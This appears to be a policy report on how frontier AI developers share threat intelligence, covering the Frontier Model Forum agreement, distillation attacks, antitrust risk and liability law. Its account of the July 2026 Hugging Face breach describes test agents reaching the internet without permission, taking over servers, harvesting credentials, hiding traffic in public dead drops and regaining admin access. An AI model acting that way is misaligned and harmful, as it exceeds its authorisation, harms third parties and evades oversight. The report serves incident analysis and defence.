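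Even with technique numbers, a record would still have no place for a prompt, a model version or the reason for linking a set of accounts. Standards bodies would need to define objects for things that STIX now treats as ordinary files and software, such as a set of weights, a training run or a conversation with a model. AI developers need not wait for them, because STIX 2.1 lets any organisation publish an extension with its own fields. The six companies in the Frontier Model Forum's pilot could agree on a handful of fields, and only their own software would have to support them. That agreement would not settle whether the 2015 Act protects what they put in those fields. A completed record of a jailbreak would also give a competitor a working attack on the sender's model.

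## The Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement and the problem of competition

A developer that sends a rival a working jailbreak has to trust the rival to use it only for defence. To make that trust reasonable, the Frontier Model Forum's member firms signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025 that limits who receives shared information, which subjects it covers, and what recipients may do with it.

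### What the members agreed to share

The Forum has had the task of building such an exchange since its launch in July 2023. According to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Forum spent the year before the signing working out the scope and legal protections with its members' experts and lawyers. It also tried a simpler kind of warning, helping to notify researchers at the other firms when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published its threat reports.

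The agreement covers three categories of information. Its purpose is to manage serious risks to national security and public safety, such as advanced cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

| Category | The Forum's examples | A case that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Jailbreaks, inputs built to mislead a model, poisoned training data | A prompt that gets past a model's refusal to help with weapons |
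| Threats | Attackers, their methods, indicators | The address from which an intruder copied a checkpoint |
| Capabilities of concern | A model's ability to help with weapons or cyberattacks, or to act autonomously | A test in which an unreleased model breaks into a realistic company network |

These categories cover less than a bank's security team does. The Forum defines threats as attempts to access or manipulate a frontier model without authorisation. Stealing a checkpoint clearly qualifies. The phishing emails that SweetSpecter sent to OpenAI's staff would qualify only if the hackers were after the company's models rather than, say, its customers' data. The Forum's examples do not include distillation, although harvesting a model's outputs through false accounts can reasonably count as unauthorised access.

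The Frontier Model Forum also lists nine purposes for which members may use what they receive, including threat detection, safeguards, model evaluations and incident response. If Lab A sends Lab B a jailbreak, Lab B may try it on its own model, add it to its tests, and generate data to train the model to resist it. Lab B may not use it to win a customer by showing how easily Lab A's model can be jailbroken. The Forum doesn't explain how anyone would detect such a violation. Detection would be especially difficult for information about capabilities of concern, because a researcher who learns what a rival's unreleased model can do will remember it when planning the next product.

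Only member firms may take part. They are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, the same six that the Forum's executive director named to a House subcommittee in June 2026 (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). Non-members include xAI, the Canadian developer Cohere and the Chinese companies that some members accuse of distillation. The Forum said in February 2026 that it intended to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers, and in May it was still working on this.

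### What the members say they have shared

According to the Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 progress report, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, members have shared information in the agreed categories, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. They have also used the agreement to prepare guidance and test data on dual-use prompts, which are questions about biology or computer security that a legitimate researcher or an attacker might ask. The Forum's May brief adds that the exchange has led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but does not describe any.

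Outsiders can't check much of this. The Frontier Model Forum's standing page, *FMF Information Sharing*, lists three publications about the exchange: the 2025 announcement, the progress report and the May brief. None of them reports how many items were shared, how many members sent any, or how much time passed between a discovery and the warning. The government's AIS feed also appeared to be working well until auditors counted how few participants sent anything. No outside auditor publishes such counts for the Forum.

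The Forum has good reason to keep the content secret, but it could say how many of the six had sent at least one item that year. If all six had, that figure would remove much of the doubt about free-riding without revealing what any one company sent.

The best independent evidence that members use the channel is an exchange about distillation, which people who knew of it described to journalists and one of the companies confirmed.

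### The exchange on distillation

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using false accounts to train their models on Claude's answers (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts.

| Developer | Exchanges | What it sought, according to Anthropic | Evidence for the attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
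| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Written-out reasoning, grading of answers, uncontroversial replies to politically sensitive questions | Account metadata that led to individual researchers |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, coding, computer vision | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding and tool use | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that matched its published product plans |

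The accounts averaged only about 700 exchanges each, so a single account could pass for a busy customer. Anthropic could recognise the campaigns because many accounts sent variations of the same prompt, aimed at the same narrow skill. The DeepSeek accounts also shared payment methods and synchronised their requests. The developers bought access from resellers, which replace a banned account with a new one. One reseller ran more than 20,000 false accounts at once and mixed the harvesting requests with those of unrelated customers.

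Anthropic discovered MiniMax's distillation campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If distillers generally go after the newest model, the lab that most needs a warning is the one about to release a model, but competitors should not tell each other their release plans. A lab that detects a campaign would therefore have to warn every other lab rather than guess which is next.

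Some sharing had taken place by then. Anthropic said that other companies had in some cases confirmed its attributions after seeing the same actors on their own platforms, and that it was sending technical indicators to other labs, cloud providers and the authorities. In April, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were exchanging information through the Forum to detect distillation. The longer version in Hindustan Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, reported that OpenAI confirmed it took part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. None of the companies has published a list of what it sent.

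The exchange does not include xAI, although the US agencies also named Grok as a target. A distiller whose accounts all three labs had closed could still have gone to xAI, which would not have had the labs' warnings unless one of the labs had sent them separately.

Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, points out that distillers can also buy conversations that other people have had with a model, which is harder to stop than direct harvesting. Such a buyer may never open an account with the lab, so members would have no suspicious account to compare, even if more labs joined the exchange.

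Anthropic's account warrants some caution. The company supports US restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, and it used the report to argue that these restrictions work better than they seem to, because Chinese developers had made part of their progress by copying. It published its conclusions but not the account data, so outsiders cannot test the attributions. The size of a campaign is also a poor guide to how much the resulting model gained from it. DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges. As of April, none of the three US labs had shown how much Chinese developers' progress depended on distillation, according to the Hindustan Times version.

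Bloomberg's sources said that the exchange remained limited because the companies were unsure what antitrust guidance allowed them to share. Meserole made the same point to Congress in June, asking for clear guidance under antitrust and export control law and adding that guidance on distillation would be especially valuable. Unlike an ordinary warning, a distillation warning concerns suspicious accounts run by people who sell competing models, often more cheaply. If the exchange succeeds, it makes the members' networks safer and weakens rivals that undercut them on price.

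### Whether a rival's breach is good for business

The argument that competition prevents sharing includes more than antitrust concerns. A lab that has caught an intruder might not warn a competitor because it could gain customers if the competitor were breached, and because admitting the intrusion could frighten its own customers and investors. It can also read other members' warnings without sending any, and it may worry that talking to a competitor invites a lawsuit.

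Lab A could gain or lose from a breach at Lab B, depending on the attack. Suppose that failing to recognise the attacker would cost Lab B $100 million. In the earlier example, one timely warning raised the next lab's chance of recognising the attacker from 0.30 to 0.51, so a warning would save Lab B an average of $21 million (0.21 × $100 million). If the breach also cost Lab A a tenth as much as Lab B, sending the warning would save Lab A an average of $2.1 million. If Lab A instead picked up new business worth a tenth of Lab B's losses, sending the warning would cost it an average of $2.1 million.

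Distillation of Lab B's model hurts both labs, because a cheap model trained on Lab B's outputs also competes with Lab A. Both labs also lose if a foreign government steals Lab B's weights and passes them to its own industry. The theft of Lab B's customer records could help Lab A, since some of those customers might switch to it. But Lab A might still lose if the theft made people more wary of all chatbots, as bankers fear when a competitor is robbed.

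Some members also own parts of others. *The "Safety" Cartel* (aicentral, 2026), a critical commentary on cooperation between the labs, reports that Microsoft owns roughly 27% of OpenAI and that Amazon has a large stake in Anthropic. Microsoft would bear more than a quarter of any fall in OpenAI's value. These stakes make warnings more likely, but they also make regulators more suspicious of cooperation, because the companies are less independent than they look.

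The objection is therefore weak for the attacks that AI developers discuss most, but stronger for ordinary data theft, which the Forum's agreement mostly leaves out.

### What a company loses by admitting a breach

The worry about reputation is more serious, but it applies only to failures. AI developers publicise attacks that they caught, as OpenAI did with SweetSpecter's emails and Anthropic did with the distillation campaigns and GTG-1002. Such reports make a company look alert, whereas disclosing the stolen checkpoint would make Lab A look inattentive. A company that is about to sell shares to the public has more reason than usual to keep a theft like that quiet. The Forum acknowledges the problem in its May brief, where it warns that sharing quickly loses its value if companies fear penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage.

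Lab A doesn't have to disclose that the attacker stole a checkpoint, because Lab B can search its logs without knowing that. In a group of six, the others may guess. But the Forum's agreement keeps the information among companies that have failures of their own to keep private, and any of them may be the next to need discretion.

The carriers that founded C2 ISAC included their competitors but left out the federal agencies, which suggests that companies can fear their government more than each other.

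### Reading without contributing

Free-riding weakened the government's feed, but among six companies, one that shares nothing is easier to notice, at least for the Forum's staff. Because the agreement is voluntary, the only penalty may be that the others share less.

Distillation gives a lab another reason to contribute. A campaign spread over several labs can look harmless to each of them, so Lab A may need to ask whether Lab B has seen the same cards, addresses or prompts, which means revealing them. Lab B's answer then helps both, much as Anthropic relied on other companies to confirm who was behind some of its accounts. A lab that only read the others' reports would learn about their distillers but have a harder time identifying its own.

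Sharing a jailbreak is different, because Lab A gains nothing directly by telling Lab B about one, and Lab B can fix its own model without giving anything in return. The report may also reveal a flaw in Lab A's product, since a model's safeguards are part of what the company sells. The comparison with banks is weakest here, because a bank that reports a phishing email doesn't reveal a defect in its loans. If members do free-ride, they probably do it more with jailbreaks than with distillation, but the Forum has published nothing that would settle the question.

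### What the antitrust agencies said in 2014

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce US antitrust law, answered the legal objection for ordinary threat data in April 2014, after learning that lawyers were warning companies against sharing such data with competitors. In their *Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing of Cybersecurity Information*, the agencies wrote that "properly designed sharing of cyber threat information should not raise antitrust concerns."

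The agencies said they would judge such an exchange under the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's overall effect on competition instead of condemning it outright. They would consider why the companies share, what they share, and whether the sharing is likely to raise prices or reduce output, quality or innovation. Virus signatures and the addresses behind attacks are technical information that helps others defend themselves, but competitors who know each other's current and future prices, costs, output and business plans can coordinate.

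They pointed to a case from 2000, when the Electric Power Research Institute, a non-profit research body for the energy industry, wanted companies to exchange security practices and information about vulnerabilities, and perhaps later to discuss live attacks. The Justice Department said it did not intend to challenge the plan, because participants would not discuss prices, recommend vendors or talk about future product innovation. The department gives such answers in business review letters, which any company can request for a planned project. As of 2014, this was the only cybersecurity exchange the department had reviewed.

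No agency has worked through the kinds of information that AI developers might share. The following table applies the statement's reasoning to them.

| What a developer might share | What the 2014 reasoning suggests |
|---|---|
| The address or account behind a break-in | Low risk. It matches the agencies' own examples. |
| A jailbreak | Low risk if recipients use it only to fix their own models. It resembles the vulnerabilities in the 2000 case. |
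| Signs that accounts belong to a distiller | Low risk for the technical signs. Higher if the labs agree together whom to ban, since that can look like a boycott of a competitor. |
| What an unreleased model can do | Higher risk, because it reveals something about future products. |
| When to release a model, or how fast to train the next one | Highest risk. These are decisions about output and product plans. |

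The third row suggests that, in the distillation exchange, the labs can share evidence but each should decide alone which accounts to close. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, a legal analysis from autumn 2026, advises companies to define their cooperation narrowly, keep sensitive commercial information out of it, make their own decisions, and consider whether the arrangement shuts others out. The fourth row is awkward for the Forum, whose third category is capabilities of concern. A finding that a model can help with a dangerous pathogen may be both vital safety information and a hint about a competitor's progress. The Forum says that its legal arrangements ensure antitrust compliance, but it has not published them.

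The statement tells companies what the two agencies intend to do, but state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can still sue. A court may find the agencies' view persuasive but does not have to follow it. The agencies wrote the statement for attacks on computer networks. The definition they cited includes unauthorised exfiltration of information from a system, and it is debatable whether that covers answers a model gave to a paying account. The statement also relied on guidelines from 2000 on collaboration among competitors, which the agencies withdrew in December 2024. According to aicentral, they asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026 and had not issued one by July.

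These limits matter less for indicators than for the rest of the table. The statement also rests on a 1978 Supreme Court decision, *United States v. United States Gypsum*, which no agency can withdraw. The decision recognised that exchanges of information among competitors do not always harm competition. The 2015 Act later added an antitrust exemption. Banks have exchanged threat data since 1999 under rules that forbid discussing prices or boycotts, and the carriers set up their center in 2026 despite the withdrawal of the guidelines. AI developers seem unlikely to run a greater risk than banks or carriers by sending each other an attacker's address.

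In April 2026, shortly after Bloomberg's report, a journalist asked Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, about the distillation exchange. According to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026), he declined to comment on it specifically, but said that the division monitors the AI industry, would consider "creative solutions" and would still crack down on unlawful collaboration. His answer would have given a cautious lawyer at an AI developer little reassurance.

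### The dispute of September 2026

The antitrust question became much more public on 12 September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on developers to slow work on the most capable models until safety research caught up. He wrote that the US government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) says the requested waiver would let competing labs discuss joint limits on the pace of development.

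Three days later Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, told reporters that his company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks and that they did not need a waiver to do so. Infocom, a Greek news site, reports that he gave no details. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, relaying Bloomberg, reports that the talks appeared to be about cooperating on safety, not agreeing to slow down. Lehane and Amodei may therefore have disagreed less than it seemed. Companies can discuss how to test models for dangerous behaviour without agreeing on how fast to build them, and only an agreement on pace comes close to what antitrust law normally forbids.

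Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of Cohere, called the idea the latest attempt by Silicon Valley's established companies to shape regulation, and argued that "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver" could not write the rules for such an important technology. Cohere competes with those companies, so Gomez has an interest in the outcome, but his concern is reasonable because a company that helps set a safety threshold also influences when its competitors' models may pass it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were by then planning their own standards body without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

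Gomez's objection applies less to the exchange of threat data, which sets no rules for anyone. But a different version of it applies if six large companies warn only each other about attackers, because smaller developers then become easier targets and look less safe to customers. Admitting the smaller developers or sending them the warnings would fix this, and neither requires an antitrust waiver.

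The head of the FTC, Andrew Ferguson, was harsher. Speaking for himself, he said he was alarmed when companies asked for both regulation and an antitrust exemption, because the combination would protect them from challengers. Two former Biden administration officials were also unconvinced. Lina Khan, who led the FTC, wrote that AI was not exempt from existing law. Jonathan Kanter, who led the antitrust division, said that legitimate cooperation on safety and security did not need an exemption because the law does not prohibit it, according to the Mondaq analysis.

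The Justice Department was more open. Stanley Woodward, who now heads the antitrust division, said on 17 September that the administration was considering updating the 2014 guidance to cover threats from AI, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. He promised a meeting to any frontier lab that wanted one and said none had asked.

### Threat data and the pace of development

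The argument over Amodei's essay mixed two kinds of cooperation, sharing threat intelligence and agreeing to delay models, that carry very different legal risks. If Lab A tells Lab B which accounts harvested its model, both can still release what they like, when they like. But if they agree to delay their next models, customers get less than competition would have given them, however good the reason. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that a court could treat such an agreement as a restriction on output or innovation under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, and that the statutory protection for joint research covers it only in part.

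On 18 September, six days after the essay appeared, a plaintiff named Buist filed a private lawsuit against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI (now also known as SpaceXAI), according to *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues that AI-safety coordination could become an antitrust* (Hetzscholdt, 2026). The complaint alleges a pact to slow development. The filing doesn't show that the complaint has merit, and the case is about pace, not threat data. Still, it may make the companies' lawyers more nervous about every joint meeting, including those in which engineers only compare lists of suspicious accounts.

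Congress has considered a separate solution. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed a narrow antitrust exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data, which would presumably include distillation. According to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026), senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. In August, *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) also discussed a proposed bill to keep antitrust law from discouraging legitimate work on AI security. The exemption was not yet law when the September dispute began.

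*Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a later proposal that would produce federal guidance on distillation attacks through NIST and bring companies together on cyber defence. The guidance could help labs agree on what a distillation campaign looks like, but it would not answer the antitrust question, since NIST does not enforce antitrust law.

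The labs could have sought antitrust guidance on their distillation exchange without waiting for Congress, by describing it to the Justice Department and requesting a business review letter, as the electricity researchers did in 2000. Yet more than five months after people familiar with the exchange blamed antitrust uncertainty for its limits, Woodward said that his office had not heard from the companies. They may have preferred uncertainty to a written refusal, or worried that a request would draw attention to their other joint work. Either reason is understandable, but their silence suggests that the uncertainty was not hindering them enough to make them ask.

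*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators by 7 October. They wanted a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. A request for permission to compare distillers' accounts would have been much easier to grant, and would probably do better if the companies made it separately.

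## The Hugging Face breach of July 2026: what was shared, and when

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when agents running on those models broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. OpenAI says it did not intend this. Unlike the distillers that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had shared information about, who were outsiders to all three companies, this intruder came from inside a lab. Hugging Face announced the break-in before either company knew where it had come from, so the case shows how quickly two AI companies could work out what had happened.

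### The dates

Most of the dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August. Times are in UTC.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team notices agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI's responders to a hacking test called ExploitGym. On-call staff advise that they need not stop it |
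| 5–6 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal server for software packages. It tells the vendor, JFrog, about the flaw the next day |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI at 12:03. Staff begin stopping the test at 17:37 |
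| 20 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face to replace stolen credentials, and the two companies find that they are probably investigating the same incident |
| 21 July | OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible |
| 27 July | Hugging Face publishes a detailed technical timeline |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its report, and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research publish theirs |

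Hugging Face counts a longer attack, from 9 to 13 July, because it includes the agents' activity on a third party's server from which they launched the attack. The sources also differ by a day on OpenAI's first contact. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, gives 16 July, based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. OpenAI's later and fuller report gives 17 July.

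Nobody outside the two companies has checked what OpenAI's staff knew and when. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that its three investigators spent six days in total at OpenAI's offices, studying how the agents behaved. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. Redwood Research says that it took no payment from OpenAI and that OpenAI's own investigation was out of scope. The 91-page report is therefore good evidence about the attack, but the account of how OpenAI reacted to the warnings in May and June, and what it did after 13 July, comes from OpenAI itself.

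### What Hugging Face published first

On 16 July, three days after the attack ended, Hugging Face did not know who the attacker was or which model powered the attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the techniques in prose. A malicious dataset made one of the company's servers run the attacker's code. The attacker then collected credentials, spread to several groups of internal servers over a weekend, and sent commands through public web services. The attacker had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but the company had found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts. It advised users to replace their access tokens.

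The post contains no addresses, domains, file hashes, account names, ATT&CK identifiers or STIX file. Hugging Face already had some of this material, as it wrote that it had used AI agents to extract indicators from more than 17,000 logged events. It did not explain why it left the indicators out, though the investigation was only days old and the company was still working out whether the attacker had reached customers' data.

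An analyst could easily have added technique numbers. Running code through a malicious dataset fits T1190, Exploit Public-Facing Application, and sending commands through public services fits T1102, Web Service. The numbers would have helped other hosting sites check their defences, but many attackers use both techniques, so the numbers would not have pointed to OpenAI.

The later documents give more detail but are no easier for software to use. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), the timeline of 27 July, explains how the attacker got in and moved around, with examples of the commands it ran. The table of key events in OpenAI's August report gives times to the minute, but it has no ATT&CK numbers either. As with Anthropic's report on GTG-1002, other companies put the information into a form software could use. Elastic, a security software vendor, matched each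 stage of the attack to its own detection rules.

Ordinary indicators would have been of mixed value. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the agents passed commands and stolen data through more than a hundred single-use addresses on a service that records web requests, and through text-sharing sites and public datasets on Hugging Face itself, instead of setting up their own server. A company that blocked all of these services would also block much legitimate work. The agents also disguised their traffic with a key specific to the campaign. A simple scan of the logs recovered only a quarter of the stolen secrets, and a scan that used the key recovered four times as many. That key and the decoding method would have been the most useful things to send another victim, but STIX can carry them only as a free-text note or a detection rule.

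Some of the evidence was public while the attack was still going on. *Dead drops in public*, a security vendor's account in SC Media, reports that the vendor's monitoring found two open repositories on Hugging Face where the agents had stored tools and stolen files. The vendor retrieved 510 of the 544 items, which the agents had uploaded over about eight and a half hours on 11 and 12 July. Hugging Face had also automatically sent the files to VirusTotal, which scans files for malware and lets paying subscribers examine them. The files included a working cloud credential that anyone who found it could have used that evening. The vendor says it reported the material to the affected party but does not give the date.

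### How the companies traced the source

The two companies made the connection by comparing credentials. On 20 July OpenAI's responders were examining an account on a file storage service run by a company that OpenAI calls only Organization 1. Agents had used the account to store stolen data and tools. Some of the files contained Hugging Face credentials, so OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them in response to its own break-in.

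Hugging Face then supplied two more matches from its investigation, the same Organization 1 account and the hostname (network name) of OpenAI's package server. Each of these is an indicator in the ordinary sense. The credentials and the storage account showed that both companies were looking at the same activity, and the hostname linked it to a machine run by OpenAI.

OpenAI's report does not state when Hugging Face found the hostname, or whether anyone there had recognised it as OpenAI's before 20 July. This matters because OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July to ask whether it was itself among the victims. If OpenAI had also asked for the attacker's indicators and searched its own outgoing traffic for them, or if Hugging Face had offered them, the companies might have found the link to OpenAI that day.

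### Whom the companies told privately

Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement and promised to contact affected parties directly. It also gave feedback to the companies whose commercial models it had tried to use in its investigation. The models' safeguards had blocked its requests containing real attack commands, so it ran the analysis on GLM-5.2, a model it could download and run itself.

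OpenAI told JFrog about the first flaw on 6 July and about others later. In a 28 July update to its public admission, OpenAI (2026) adds that its models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more accounts during other tests. OpenAI was still notifying the owners of those services. It does not name them or give dates, so outsiders cannot tell how long each one waited to be told. The post does not mention a report to the authorities, and neither it nor Hugging Face's first disclosure mentions the Frontier Model Forum or any sharing center.

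The vendor therefore heard within a day, while some service owners had still not heard eight days after OpenAI traced the attack. Security teams have routinely told vendors about flaws for decades. Such a report makes the sender look like a helpful researcher, and the vendor can fix the flaw without asking how the sender found it. But a message to a service owner has to explain what the sender's own system did in the owner's accounts.

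### From discovery to telling the victim

Hugging Face heard quickly compared with other cases in 2026. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). OpenAI learned in August of the problem involving the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and told the Australian government on 10 September.

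| Case | The company finds out | The victim hears from it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 20 July, after an alert on 19 July | 20 July | The same day, or about a day from the alert |
| Medicare portal | August | 10 September | 10 to 40 days |
| Three organisations breached by Anthropic's models | April at the earliest | By 30 July, if Anthropic told them before the public | At most four months, and possibly much less |

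The four months in the last row are an upper limit, because they include any time before Anthropic noticed. Adding Google's and Meta's test breaches to the comparison would require knowing when each company found out and when it told the victim.

OpenAI's same-day notice also deserves limited credit, because OpenAI needed Hugging Face to disable the stolen credentials. The break-in was already public, and Hugging Face held evidence that led to an OpenAI server, so silence would have gained OpenAI little and could have looked terrible later. The Medicare case is probably a better guide to how long a victim waits to be notified when it has not yet announced a breach.

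The result also depends on what counts as finding out. *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, by Metz and Stone, focuses on the fact that OpenAI's staff knew about agents reaching the internet in late May. On 26 May agents had also used six exposed Hugging Face user tokens, in a separate run that OpenAI considers unrelated to the July break-in. If OpenAI knew about this at the time, the tokens' owners waited much longer than a day to hear of it, but OpenAI does not state when it learned of it. A company will nearly always look prompt if the delay is measured from when it became sure. A useful rule would measure the delay from when the company had reason to suspect that its system had entered somebody else's.

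### When a member's system is the intruder

Sector centers assume that their members are victims. When a bank reports a phishing email to FS-ISAC, it is describing what somebody else did, and FS-ISAC can hide the bank's name without making the warning less useful. But if Lab A's own agents have broken into another company, the warning has to name Lab A to be useful to the victim, because only Lab A can stop the agents, preserve their logs and list what they took.

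The sender is also admitting to more than weak defences, which is embarrassing and may give evidence to a regulator, a prosecutor or the victim's lawyers. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, asked why OpenAI was not facing charges under the main US computer crime law, and compared the case to the Morris worm of 1988, an experiment that also escaped its author's control. A lawyer at an AI developer who reads that question will want to review any message before an engineer sends it, which takes time.

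In July The Decoder reported that METR had documented dozens of incidents of misbehaving agents across all the major AI companies, though most were presumably much less serious than this one. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let outsiders investigate or review the worst. A shared log might make it a little easier for companies to admit incidents, because every member would have entries of its own.

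Common formats don't suit this situation well. When Lab B receives an indicator, its software normally searches for incoming attacks and may then add the address to a blocklist. In July, the most important match was in OpenAI's outgoing traffic and on its own server. A STIX sighting doesn't show whether Lab B was the target or the source unless Lab B attaches the underlying traffic data.

### Whether a center would have shortened the delay

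A sharing center could not have helped in the weeks before 11 July, because OpenAI had not recognised the warnings. It had the evidence, but its on-call staff judged that the test could continue, and the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand what the agents' message board meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as missed warnings. At most, OpenAI could have told other labs in early July that agents had taken over its package server, so that any lab running the same software could check its own.

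Sharing threat intelligence could not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. According to noze, several of the company's security tools raised signals during the attack, but nobody put them together in time. By the time Hugging Face had anything to share, the attack was almost over.

Sharing might have helped in the seven days from 13 to 20 July. If Hugging Face had sent its indicators, including the Organization 1 account and the hostname, to a center on 16 July, and OpenAI had searched for them that day, OpenAI would have found its own server four days sooner. It would probably have shut down the test before 19 July, when agents in its research systems used a key left over from the earlier attack to regain administrator access and went on to read 956 stored secrets. An earlier match would have helped OpenAI as much as Hugging Face. This assumes that Hugging Face had found the hostname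 by 16 July, and the companies have not said whether it had.

Hugging Face does not belong to the Frontier Model Forum, so the Forum's exchange would not have carried its indicators. A direct conversation could have worked as well as a sharing center, since OpenAI and Hugging Face were already in touch on 17 July. The advantage of a center is that the victim doesn't have to guess whom to call. On 16 July Hugging Face thought that the attacker might be using a jailbroken commercial model or one that anybody could download, so it had many companies to ask.

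Unlike the banks' center, a center for AI developers would need to require its members to search their outgoing traffic, and above all their test environments, as well as check for incoming attacks. It could also keep a confidential list of the hostnames and addresses that each member's research systems use, so that an analyst could match a victim's report to a member within minutes and call that member privately. Members might refuse to supply these details, since the list would reveal their infrastructure and be a valuable target for spies. Leaving the search to each member avoids that risk but relies on companies to look for evidence against themselves.

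There is also a case for keeping such indicators off the public web. Agents were still active in OpenAI's systems on 19 July and fetched a published exploit that day. Such an agent could also read a list of the traces its victim had found and avoid leaving them again. A private channel lowers that risk, as long as members' own agents cannot read it.

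## The 2015 information-sharing law and the problem of liability

OpenAI protected Hugging Face by asking it to replace its stolen credentials, but in doing so it also told the company, and potentially its lawyers, where those credentials had been. Ordinary warnings are less risky for the sender, but a description of an attack can still reveal what the sender's staff missed and when they knew about it.

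Congress passed the 2015 Act to make clear that companies may lawfully share such descriptions. Wiley Rein, a law firm that advises companies on cybersecurity, writes in *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) that the Act let them share "without fear of costly, crippling litigation". This overstates the Act's protection, at least for AI developers that share mainly with one another.

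### Warning a rival and warning the government

If Lab A, the fictitious developer, describes the theft of its checkpoint to Lab B and CISA, others could use the description against Lab A in several ways. Shareholders might sue over the company's earlier assurances about its security, and customers over lost data. Users might bring privacy or wiretap claims, because Lab A found the intruder by examining traffic on its own systems. A regulator could open a case, and a journalist could ask an agency for a copy of the description under public-records law. Opposing lawyers could argue that Lab A gave up attorney-client privilege (the right to keep communications with its lawyers confidential) by sharing it. A competitor could learn trade secrets from the description.

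How much the Act helps depends on who receives the description.

| Risk to Lab A | If it tells Lab B | If it tells CISA |
|---|---|---|
| A suit over the sharing itself, such as a privacy claim | A court must dismiss it | A court must dismiss it if Lab A used the official channel |
| A wiretap claim over the monitoring that found the intruder | A court must dismiss it if Lab A monitored for security | The same |
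| A suit over the theft, by shareholders or customers | No protection | No protection |
| A regulator's use of the description in an enforcement case | No rule against it | Not allowed, for lawful activities |
| A public-records request | Lab B is a private company, so these laws rarely apply | The description is exempt |
| Loss of privilege | No rule | Sending it waives nothing |
| Loss of trade secrets | Lab B must obey Lab A's lawful restrictions | Sending it waives nothing, and Lab A can mark it as proprietary |

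The shield in the U.S. Code applies to lawsuits "for the sharing or receipt" of protected information. A court must promptly dismiss a suit over Lab A's decision to warn Lab B. But if the plaintiffs claim that Lab A guarded its storage poorly, the suit can go ahead, and the Act does not stop them from obtaining the warning and using it as evidence. The warning probably adds less to their case than a cautious lawyer fears, since they could also demand the logs behind it, but it does give them a statement, dated 24 October, of what Lab A's staff believed.

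Companies need to take more care with legal privilege. They often have their lawyers hire the forensic consultants, hoping to keep the consultants' report confidential. Congress provided that sending information to the federal government waives no privilege, but it included no such provision for information sent to another company. One lab can manage this risk by giving another the attacker's address and account number but not the consultants' report, since privilege protects communications with lawyers and not the underlying facts.

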